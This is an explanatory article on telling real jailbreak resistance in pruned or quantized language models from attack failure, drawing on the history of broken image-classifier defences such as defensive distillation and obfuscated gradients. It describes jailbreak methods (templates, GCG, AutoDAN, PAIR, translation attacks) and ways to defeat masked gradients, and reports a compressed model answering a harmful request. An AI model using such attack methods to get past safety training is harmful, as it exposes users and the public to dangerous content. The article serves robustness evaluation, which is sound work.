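# Telling genuine jailbreak resistance from attack failure after a model is modified

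## What it means for a modified model to be harder to jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Jailbreak resistance is the degree to which the model keeps refusing despite such inputs. Developers often change a model after training, mostly to make it smaller and cheaper to run, and some researchers have reported that the modified model is harder to jailbreak than the original. Their usual evidence is a lower attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge (a person, a keyword rule or another model) scores as compliant. That rate can fall because the model resists better, but also because the attack stops working properly, the model loses competence or the judge errs. Researchers who defend image classifiers met the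 same problem earlier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concluded that most papers proposing a defence in that field had quickly turned out to be wrong.

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) wrapped a request about drug combinations in a role-playing story and gave it to Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, which answered with suggestions. They then set 20% of the weights in the model's attention layers to zero, without further training, and entered the same text. This time the model refused. The pruned model may resist jailbreaks better. Or this story may just have happened to work on the original, and a slightly different one might work just as well on the pruned model.

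The second reading is plausible. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a model's parameters the same and changed only the 16-bit number format used to run it. They then searched for prompts that one format refused and the other answered. On Llama 2, they found such a prompt for 68% of their harmful requests, and for 72% when they swapped the roles of the two formats. The choice of prompts can therefore make either format look safer on most of the requests.

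### Models, modifications and attacks

A neural network turns an input into an output using its weights, the numbers set during training. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. Pruning sets to zero the weights that some rule ranks as least important. Hasan and colleagues used a rule called WANDA, which scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as $|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$, the size of the weight times the size of the signals that reach it over a batch of sample text. WANDA then removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that feed each output.

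Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight moves to a nearby one. According to *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), weight-only quantization after training is among the most widely adopted forms because it takes few resources. It rounds the stored weights once and adds no rounding to the activations. Quantizing the activations too adds a rounding step between input and output, which matters a good deal for gradient-based attacks.

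A gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast some chosen quantity changes as that number changes. The quantity is usually a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. An attacker who can compute the gradient knows which way to change the input. Rounding removes this information because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Its slope is zero on the flat parts, even near a jump. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients become useless for finding attacks that still exist.

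Gradient attacks come from work on adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has designed to make a machine learning system err. In the classic image case the attacker may change every pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, too little for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives the wrong label with high confidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, sets out the two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

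$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. PGD is generally a much stronger attack.

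Text is harder to search than pixels, since nobody can change a word by a hundredth. Four kinds of attack on language models recur in the literature on compression:

- Hand-written templates are stories or instructions into which the attacker inserts any harmful request. The role-playing story above is one.
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appends a suffix to the request and improves it token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The gradient supplies a shortlist of single-token swaps, and the algorithm tries a sample of them and keeps the one that makes an agreeing reply most probable.
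- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm: it keeps the best of a population of prompts, recombines and mutates them, and repeats.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt over several rounds, guided by how the target responded.

GCG needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and weights. PAIR needs only black-box access, meaning it can send the model text and read the text it returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds a level in between, where the attacker also sees the model's probabilities for each possible token.

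Which model the attack was developed against matters just as much. A static attack uses the same prompts for every model. A transferred attack is optimized on one model and then tried on another. A direct attack is optimized on the model under test. An adaptive attack is also designed using knowledge of the specific defence or modification. Many compression studies use static or transferred attacks because they require few resources and because giving both models the same prompts seems like a fair comparison.

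### The best attack and the attack that was run

Calling a model "harder to jailbreak" is meaningful only if the attacker is specified. A threat model does this by fixing the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A test must also set a budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. In their main benchmark, Llama 2 gave no successful response to 50 harmful requests asked plainly. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, still without a jailbreak, the same model-based judge counted at least one success for half of the requests.

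With the threat model and budget fixed, a model's true vulnerability is the success rate of the best attack that they allow. Let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be the harmful requests and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of allowed attacks, and let $s_a(q_i,M)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ gets model $M$ to comply with request $q_i$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$V(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\, s_a(q_i,M).$$

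Resistance is high when $V(M)$ is low. But nobody can try every attack. A tester runs one attack $a$, or a handful, and obtains

$$S_a(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_a(q_i,M)\;\le\; V(M).$$

The inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as any of the values it ranges over. So if the judge makes no mistakes, the measured rate is a lower bound on vulnerability. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests against the original model and 25% against the modified one. Then $V$ is at least 60% for the original and at least 25% for the modified model, but the test gives no upper bound for either. The results are consistent with true values of 80% and 30%, but also with 80% and 95%.

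*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument for image classifiers, using loss instead of success. It calls the gap between the true risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Ordinary test error is right on average, so a larger test set brings it closer to the true value, but risk measured with one attack is "biased downwards", and a larger test set makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Random testing is also likely to miss rare failures. By the 2019 guide's arithmetic, a system that fails one time in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random trials.

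A successful attack demonstrates a weakness, since anyone can rerun the prompt and read the answer. But a failed attack alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or the search was poor.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to measure how often an attack misses a solution that exists. The best automated text attacks of the day had barely worked on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training: ARCA's success rate was at most 8%, and GBDA's was 1%. To find out why, the team built test cases on GPT-2, a smaller and older model, each with a solution they had already found by brute force. ARCA solved 11.1% of these and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, the two attacks solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

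ARCA's failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists. ARCA failed on 88.9% of the test cases that had a solution, and it would fail on every case that had none. Someone who thought it equally likely that a solution did or did not exist should, after seeing ARCA fail, put the probability that none exists at about 53%. With an attack that solved 95% of the solvable cases, that probability would be about 95%. These estimates assume that the target resembles the test cases. Carlini and colleagues expected aligned chat models to be harder to attack than GPT-2, which would make a failure even weaker evidence. A failed attack therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that the attack finds weaknesses where they are known to exist.

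The team conjectured that better text attacks would break models like Vicuna, and Zou and colleagues published GCG a month later. They tested whether GCG and three earlier optimizers could make Vicuna produce exact target strings. Two of the earlier optimizers, including GBDA, never succeeded, and the third succeeded 25% of the time. GCG succeeded 88% of the time. Only the search method differed, and a tester who had stopped at the earlier optimizers would have reported that Vicuna was very resistant.

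### Four sources of a lower rate

The lower bound leaves out two complications, because judges do make mistakes and because a model may comply without being able to help. Suppose that the tester wants to count useful harmful answers. The measured rate for a model $M$ is then

$$m(M) = V(M) - C(M) - G(M) + E(M).$$

$V$ is the vulnerability defined earlier, the share of requests for which some permitted attack gets the model to comply. $C$ is the share for which the model would comply but could not give a useful answer. $G$ is the share for which a permitted attack could have gotten a useful answer but the tested attack did not. $E$ is the net scoring error, which is false successes minus overlooked successes. When the measured rate drops after a modification, any of the four terms may have changed. The invented figures below show how the terms add up.

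| Share of requests (%) | Original model | Modified model | Part of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some permitted attack gets compliance ($V$) | 80 | 75 | 5, real resistance |
| Compliance without a useful answer ($C$) | 2 | 10 | 8, competence loss |
| Useful answer available but missed ($G$) | 20 | 35 | 15, search failure |
| Net scoring error ($E$) | +2 | −5 | 7, scoring error |
| Measured rate ($m$) | 60 | 25 | 35 |

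Here a paper would report a fall of 35 points, and 5 of them would be real.

Subtracting one rate from the other cancels any constant error, but modification tends to change the errors, most clearly in the case of search failure. Uesato and colleagues observe that the success of a transferred attack depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Compression makes the modified model less similar to the original, so prompts tuned on the original will tend to work less well, regardless of any change in $V$. A direct attack avoids this problem but may be hindered by rounding steps and masked gradients that the original model did not have.

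A modified model can also give fewer dangerous answers because it has become less competent. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) tested a crude variant of pruning that removed 3% of a model's parameters uniformly in one pass. Safety improved modestly, but the model scored 2.70 for usefulness, against 7.95 for a model that had gone through a standard form of preference training. Such a model gives less dangerous answers partly because all its answers are worse. Whether the damage lowers the measured jailbreak rate depends on the judge. A lenient judge may mistake gibberish for compliance, which would make the broken model look easier to jailbreak.

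Two judges can score the same attack very differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the replies back. Across 150 pairs of request and model, a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model with written scoring criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The team notes that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. But they read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give no help. If compression changes how often a model produces them, the keyword rule's error also changes, and this appears in the results as a gain or loss in safety.

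### What compression could do to refusal

Real resistance is still plausible. Hasan and colleagues explain their own result by regularization, a general term for anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. On their account, moderate pruning helps the model generalize, so that refusals learned on ordinary harmful requests carry over to strange ones. They support this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For harmful requests to which the original and pruned models assigned about the same perplexity, the pruned model assigned the higher perplexity once the request was placed in a jailbreak template. The pruned model therefore responds more strongly to artificial wording. This mechanism is reasonable, and if it is correct, the pruned model should also resist new templates written with access to that model. The greater sensitivity would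 probably help less against attacks in natural prose, which have little artificial wording to detect.

Pruning appears to improve safety more when the weights are chosen for that purpose. The targeted method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* cut the rate of unsafe responses from 24.2% to 4.33% on one Mistral model and from 15.8% to 3.83% on another, while largely preserving their usefulness. This is good evidence that removing weights can make a model safer in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about WANDA or 4-bit rounding, which are designed to preserve the model's general performance and would improve safety only as a side effect.

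The case for harm is at least as strong. Safety training may encode refusal in small weights, and pruning by size, which deletes the smallest weights first, would then remove refusal early. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason pruning by size destabilizes safety behaviour. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes a different mechanism, in which pruning pushes together the separate regions that harmless and adversarial prompts occupy in a model's internal representations. The model becomes worse at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, while its general reasoning stays mostly intact. Harm may not require a special mechanism. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), generic disturbances such as rounding error or random noise in the weights can be enough to degrade safety behaviour.

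The direction can even differ from one compression level to the next. In its review of earlier work, *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes weakens a model's tendency to refuse and sometimes accidentally strengthens it. Losses are easier to establish than gains, because one answer to a request the original model refused proves that the compressed model has lost a refusal, while no single refusal could prove that it had gained one. In a case study from *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, a small Qwen model refused a harmful request at 16 bits and answered it in full at 4 bits, without a jailbreak.

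## Defensive distillation and the image defences of 2018

Image classifiers supply the clearest record of modifications that seemed to add resistance, because other researchers attacked many of them again with better methods and measured how much resistance remained. An early example is defensive distillation, a way of retraining a classifier. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks). Their attack changed a limited number of pixels to make the network give a particular wrong label. On MNIST it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against the ordinary network and 0.45% against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered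 images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points, so a loss of classifying ability could not explain the result. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood FGSM, the one-step gradient attack.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made three small changes to the original attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled MNIST network. The modified attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, though they caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they chose the changes to suit distilled networks. The original attack's success rate had dropped from 95.89% to 0.45% almost entirely because it failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

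### How distillation hid the gradient

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Its last layer, the softmax, then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and runs that network at temperature 1.

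Papernot and colleagues reasonably expected this to help because probabilities carry more information than a bare label. A badly written 7, for example, might be labelled 60% a 7 and 40% a 1. A network trained on such labels should fit its training images less tightly and react more smoothly to small changes. They also derived that the outputs become less sensitive to the inputs as $T$ grows, but the derivation assumes fixed logits, and training changes them. Because the softmax divides every logit by $T$, the network learns logits about $T$ times larger to reach the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that at $T=100$, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. At test time the temperature goes back to 1, so the softmax no longer scales down the enlarged logits.

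Two classes are enough to see the effect. Let $g$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other, and $p$ the probability of the correct class at temperature 1. With the usual training loss, $\mathcal{L}=-\log p$, the gradient that an attacker computes is

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=-(1-p)\,\nabla_x g,\qquad 1-p=\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

The factor $1-p$ is the error signal, the label minus the probability. With a gap of 5 it is only about 0.0067, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each component of the gradient, so any nonzero value is enough. With a gap of 100 the signal is about $4\times10^{-44}$. The 32-bit number closest to $p$ is then exactly 1, so the computed signal is exactly 0. The gradient gives no direction, and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

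The classifier is as easy to fool as before. It chooses the class with the larger logit, so its decision boundary lies where $g=0$. Multiplying every logit by 20 turns a gap of 5 into 100 but leaves a gap of 0 unchanged, so every image that crossed the boundary before still crosses it. An attacker who divides the logits by 20 before applying the softmax recovers the signal of 0.0067. Dividing by the temperature was the main change Carlini and Wagner made.

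The original study contained a hint of this. Papernot and colleagues measured the size of the gradients for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the network distilled at $T=100$, the average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence that the distilled model was smoother and therefore more robust. But their software used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$, so many of these gradients were probably exactly zero.

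They had also found that the attack succeeded less often at higher temperatures. On MNIST, it succeeded in 91% of attempts at $T=1$, 24.67% at $T=5$ and 0.45% at $T=100$. Raising the temperature did cause the attack to fail, and a trend like this looks like good evidence that a modification works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reproduced the trend with the old attack. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger attack of their own, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network.

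The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. But an attack counted as a success however much it changed the image, so the size of the change is more informative. For a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation raised the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered image from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is proportionally large, but a distance of 0.60 spread over the image's 3,072 colour values is a typical change of only about 1% of the brightness range. Distillation may have added a little resistance, but the old attack made it look much greater than it was.

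Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin, then tested them on the distilled network. When the margin was wide enough, the distilled network misclassified all of them too. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after the attacker divided the logits by $T$.

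### Nine defences and three kinds of bad gradient

By 2018 most designers tested their defences against iterative gradient attacks with white-box access. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), excluding those that came with a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The paper's attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model used in each defence's original paper.

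Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the input, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input. The attacker runs the real model forward, rounding included, and on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a step $g$ barely changes its input, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can treat its slope as 1:

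$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many iterations. The forward pass must still use the real model. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack on some defences became many times less effective or failed. With the substitute on the backward pass only, they got past a defence that stored images at a lower bit depth, which is quantization applied to the input.

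Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly each time they run. A gradient computed on one run may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many runs. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))$$

Here $t$ is one random transformation. Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing and padding every image before classification. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and it left 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier originally got right. They described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled fresh patterns at every step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.

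Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds an image through many rounds of computation before classifying it, because the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large as it passes back through every round. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variables. Suppose the rounds together form a function $g$ that moves any image to a nearby image of some permitted kind. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs are all of that kind already, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and can then search over $z$ without differentiating through $g$.

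Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues only partly circumvented, uses a loop of this sort to replace each image with the closest match that an image-generating network can produce. The team found adversarial images among the network's own outputs, and a perfect loop would have left them unchanged. The actual loop altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy came more from the loop's errors than from the principle of the defence.

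### Two defences that resemble compression

Thermometer encoding discretizes the input by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples, raised the best adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ordinary gradient steps do not work on rows of ones and zeros, so the researchers designed an attack for discrete inputs and used it for both training and testing.

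Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead. The code for level $k$ of $l$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the colour value $x$ passes $k/l$. On the backward pass, they replaced the jump with $\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1)$, which is flat up to the same threshold and then rises steadily. They allowed each colour value to move by $\epsilon=0.031$, or 8 of 256 brightness steps. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% under the designers' attack to 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The encoding had therefore made the network less robust while appearing to raise its adversarial accuracy by almost 30 points, probably because the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for stronger ones.

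Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) is closer to the pruning of language models, though it removes activations, at random. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) added it to a trained network without retraining. In a layer with activations $h_1,\dots,h_m$, SAP makes $r$ random draws, picking activation $j$ with probability $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$ each time, and sets every activation it never picks to zero. An activation survives with probability $1-(1-p_j)^r$, so large activations nearly always survive, while small ones are often removed. SAP then divides each survivor by its survival probability to keep the layer's average output the same.

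On CIFAR-10, the original network was 89.8% accurate on clean images and 31.0% accurate under an iterative attack that could move each colour value by up to 4 brightness steps. With SAP, accuracy was 83.3% on clean images and 76.7% under attack. But when Dhillon and colleagues attacked the original network and tested the resulting images on the SAP network, its accuracy dropped to 50.8%. An attack that had never used the SAP network did far more damage than one optimized on it. The researchers correctly attributed this to iterative attacks on SAP being noisier and needing much more computation, but did not conclude that 76.7% was an overestimate.

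Athalye and colleagues wrongly reported that averaging the gradient over ten random runs brought SAP down to 0% at 8 brightness steps. Dhillon, one of SAP's designers, and Carlini, one of its attackers, corrected the result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The 2018 team had attacked a copy of SAP written by Carlini, who had left out the step that averages the defence's output over many runs. Without the averaging, the copy lost too much accuracy on clean images, so the team doubled the number of draws to compensate. This pruned fewer activations and weakened the defence. Against a correct copy, the 2018 attack produced the intended wrong label in under half of its attempts, even after more than 10,000 iterations.

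Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking. Images optimized on the undefended network produced the intended wrong label 70% of the time, so its gradients were evidently still useful. Dhillon and Carlini then applied the random pruning on the forward pass but not on the backward pass, which reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion about SAP was correct, but for two years the published evidence for it came from an attack on a different model. Dhillon and Carlini remark that the need for an unusual setting should have revealed the error. Anyone who attacks a modified language model can make the same mistake by loading a slightly different version of the modification.

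Dhillon and colleagues had also tried ordinary pruning of weights by size. Light pruning left the network about as vulnerable as before, and heavy pruning quickly ruined its accuracy on clean images. They explain that the attacker can compute the sparse network's gradient, and that the adversarial change passes through the remaining weights. On this evidence, plain weight pruning neither makes an image classifier more resistant nor hides its gradients.

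### The defence that held

Adversarial training in the form proposed by Madry and colleagues was among the nine, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claims. Ordinary training chooses weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst image within the permitted change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

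Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD approximates it at every training step. On CIFAR-10, the trained network kept 47% accuracy against attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

The 47% is less impressive than the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding, but much more credible. Gradient attacks work as expected on the network and fool it on roughly half of the images, so its gradients are evidently useful. Madry and colleagues had already run every check for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The figure is still only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, and training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited robustness to other kinds of change. Na and colleagues' variant of adversarial training also survived, but with 15% accuracy at half the permitted change. They had tested it with a strong attack from the start and had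 claimed only 16%.

Athalye and colleagues also tested whether another defence, PixelDefend, made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. PixelDefend moves each image towards what a generative model considers probable before classification. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy under attack with an ordinary classifier, but BPDA reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

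### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues used these cases to draw up a list of five signs that a model's gradients are misleading an attack. In each, the attack misses adversarial examples that must exist or that a cruder method has already found.

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it ends up worse, it has probably become stuck.
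2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so the extra information must be doing harm. Transferred attacks revealed this sign for both thermometer encoding (67% accuracy under transfer, against 80% under direct attack) and SAP.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, so success should reach 100%.
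4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 random points within the permitted range is a search without directions, and a search with good directions should beat it.
5. A larger permitted change does not bring more success. Every image allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the best attack can only improve.

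Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, recorded an extreme case of the fifth sign. A network trained only on FGSM examples was 71.0% accurate on clean images, 77.0% under FGSM with a limit of 8 brightness steps and 88.5% with a limit of 16. The attack made the images easier to classify. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at either limit.

The signs are more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. They appear only when masking has weakened a strong attack so much that a weaker one does better, or that more freedom to alter the image no longer helps it. If masking lowers the strong attack's success rate by ten points but it is still the best attack available, a tester sees nothing unusual. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case, but many researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient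 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used it this way.

Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection than CIFAR-10. Under ordinary PGD, one of the noisy networks kept 70.26% accuracy, against 65.44% for the same architecture without noise. When they averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions they tested, across two architectures and two limits on the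 change to the image. The noise had weakened the iterative attack without making it worse than the one-step attack, so the first sign never appeared.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but note that even this may not catch everything. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used a longer list of seven checks, including whether more iterations bring more success and whether direct attacks beat attacks transferred from a similar model. They applied the list to differentially private training, which, like compression, has a purpose other than robustness. It limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the weight updates, so that the finished network reveals little about any one person's data. An earlier study had found settings for this training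 that also seemed to make networks more robust.

Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the effect in the small network from that study. With strong noise and a loose limit on each example's influence, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten iterations and never reached 100%. In a second architecture, the same privacy settings produced no plateau, and the network trained without privacy was the most robust. They concluded that some settings unintentionally mask the gradients, and that private networks tend to be less robust than ordinary ones. Because nobody was trying to obstruct an attack, this case is a closer precedent for compressed language models than most of the ICLR defences, whose designers wanted robustness.

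### Measuring masking by degree

A checklist gives mostly yes-or-no answers, and Gomes wanted a number that would measure how badly a network masks its gradients. Two of the measures he proposed worked best. The first is the cosine similarity between the change FGSM makes to the image in one step and the change PGD makes in ten. It is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. The second is the average cosine similarity between PGD's accumulated changes at successive steps. If the gradient at the starting image is informative, the attack should not have to keep changing direction.

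Gomes tested the measures on CIFAR-10 networks, including eleven published defences. Nine of the defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on the first measure. The other two scored 0.45 and 0.48, and their results under attack were also suspicious. Their accuracy was 73.5% and 67.5% under PGD, but 39.0% for both under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. A network that Gomes trained with PGD scored 0.72, and its accuracy was only two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The measures therefore picked out the suspect defences with much less computation than a full set of attacks.

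These scores cannot certify a network, though. They depend on the architecture, so Gomes recommends first measuring a network of the same design that is known to be robust, and he has no theory that links a given score to a given amount of masking. The network trained only on FGSM examples, whose gradients were badly masked, scored 0.066, almost the same as the 0.064 of an ordinary undefended network that PGD reduced to 0% accuracy. A low score shows that the direction of the gradient changes sharply near the image, but it suggests masking only when the network also seems to resist some attack.

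## Binary neural networks that seemed robust

Binary neural networks use the most extreme form of quantization. Every weight, and often every activation, is either +1 or −1, so each takes one bit instead of 32. This saves memory and computation on phones and small embedded chips. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that such networks are also more robust to some adversarial attacks.

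It was plausible that binary networks would resist adversarial examples. A leading explanation of these examples was that ordinary networks are too linear, so many tiny pixel changes, each matched to the weights, add up to a large change in the output. A binary network is much less linear because its output changes in jumps. A change too small to push any neuron across its threshold can also have no effect. But this protection holds only close to a given input. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, in a related design that looks up its answers in memory tables, such local protection does not guarantee global robustness.

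The jumps also make binary networks awkward to train, because the sign function that produces each +1 or −1 has no useful slope. Developers get around this with the straight-through estimator, an older relative of BPDA that treats the slope as 1 on the backward pass. An attacker can use the same estimated gradient, so the rounding alone should not stop a gradient-based attack.

Galloway and colleagues used MNIST to compare full-precision networks, plain binary networks, and binary networks with a learned scalar. The scalar is a small trainable number (for example 0.01) that multiplies the activations in the hidden layers. They attacked the networks with the one-step method FGSM, letting every pixel change by up to 10%, 20% or 30% of the brightness range. They also made adversarial images on a small substitute network and transferred them to all three kinds. The table gives the accuracy of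 the largest networks, which had 256 filters in the first layer.

| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Direct, 10% | Direct, 20% | Direct, 30% | Transferred, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74 | 34 | 17 | 73 |
| Plain binary | 89 | 83 | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with learned scalar | 73 | 37 | 16 | 54 |

Under direct attack, the plain binary network looked far more robust than the others. It still classified clean images well, with an error rate only about one percentage point higher than the full-precision network's. Its apparent robustness also grew with size. At the largest change, it rose from 59% with 64 filters to 78% with 256.

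### What the scalar removed

The network with the scalar also had binary weights and activations, but its accuracy at the largest change was 16%, about the same as the full-precision network's. One-bit storage therefore cannot explain why the plain network was hard to attack. The difference is the size of the numbers inside the network. Weights of +1 and −1 are much larger than the small fractions typical of a full-precision network, so each layer's sums are larger too. In the 64-filter version, Galloway and colleagues found that the plain binary network's logits were about four times as large as those of the other two.

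Large logits saturate the softmax, as they did in defensive distillation, and a fourfold increase can be enough. With two classes, for example, a logit lead of 5 becomes 20, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the error signal to zero. The learned scalar shrinks the activations, which returns the logits to a normal size and restores the gradient.

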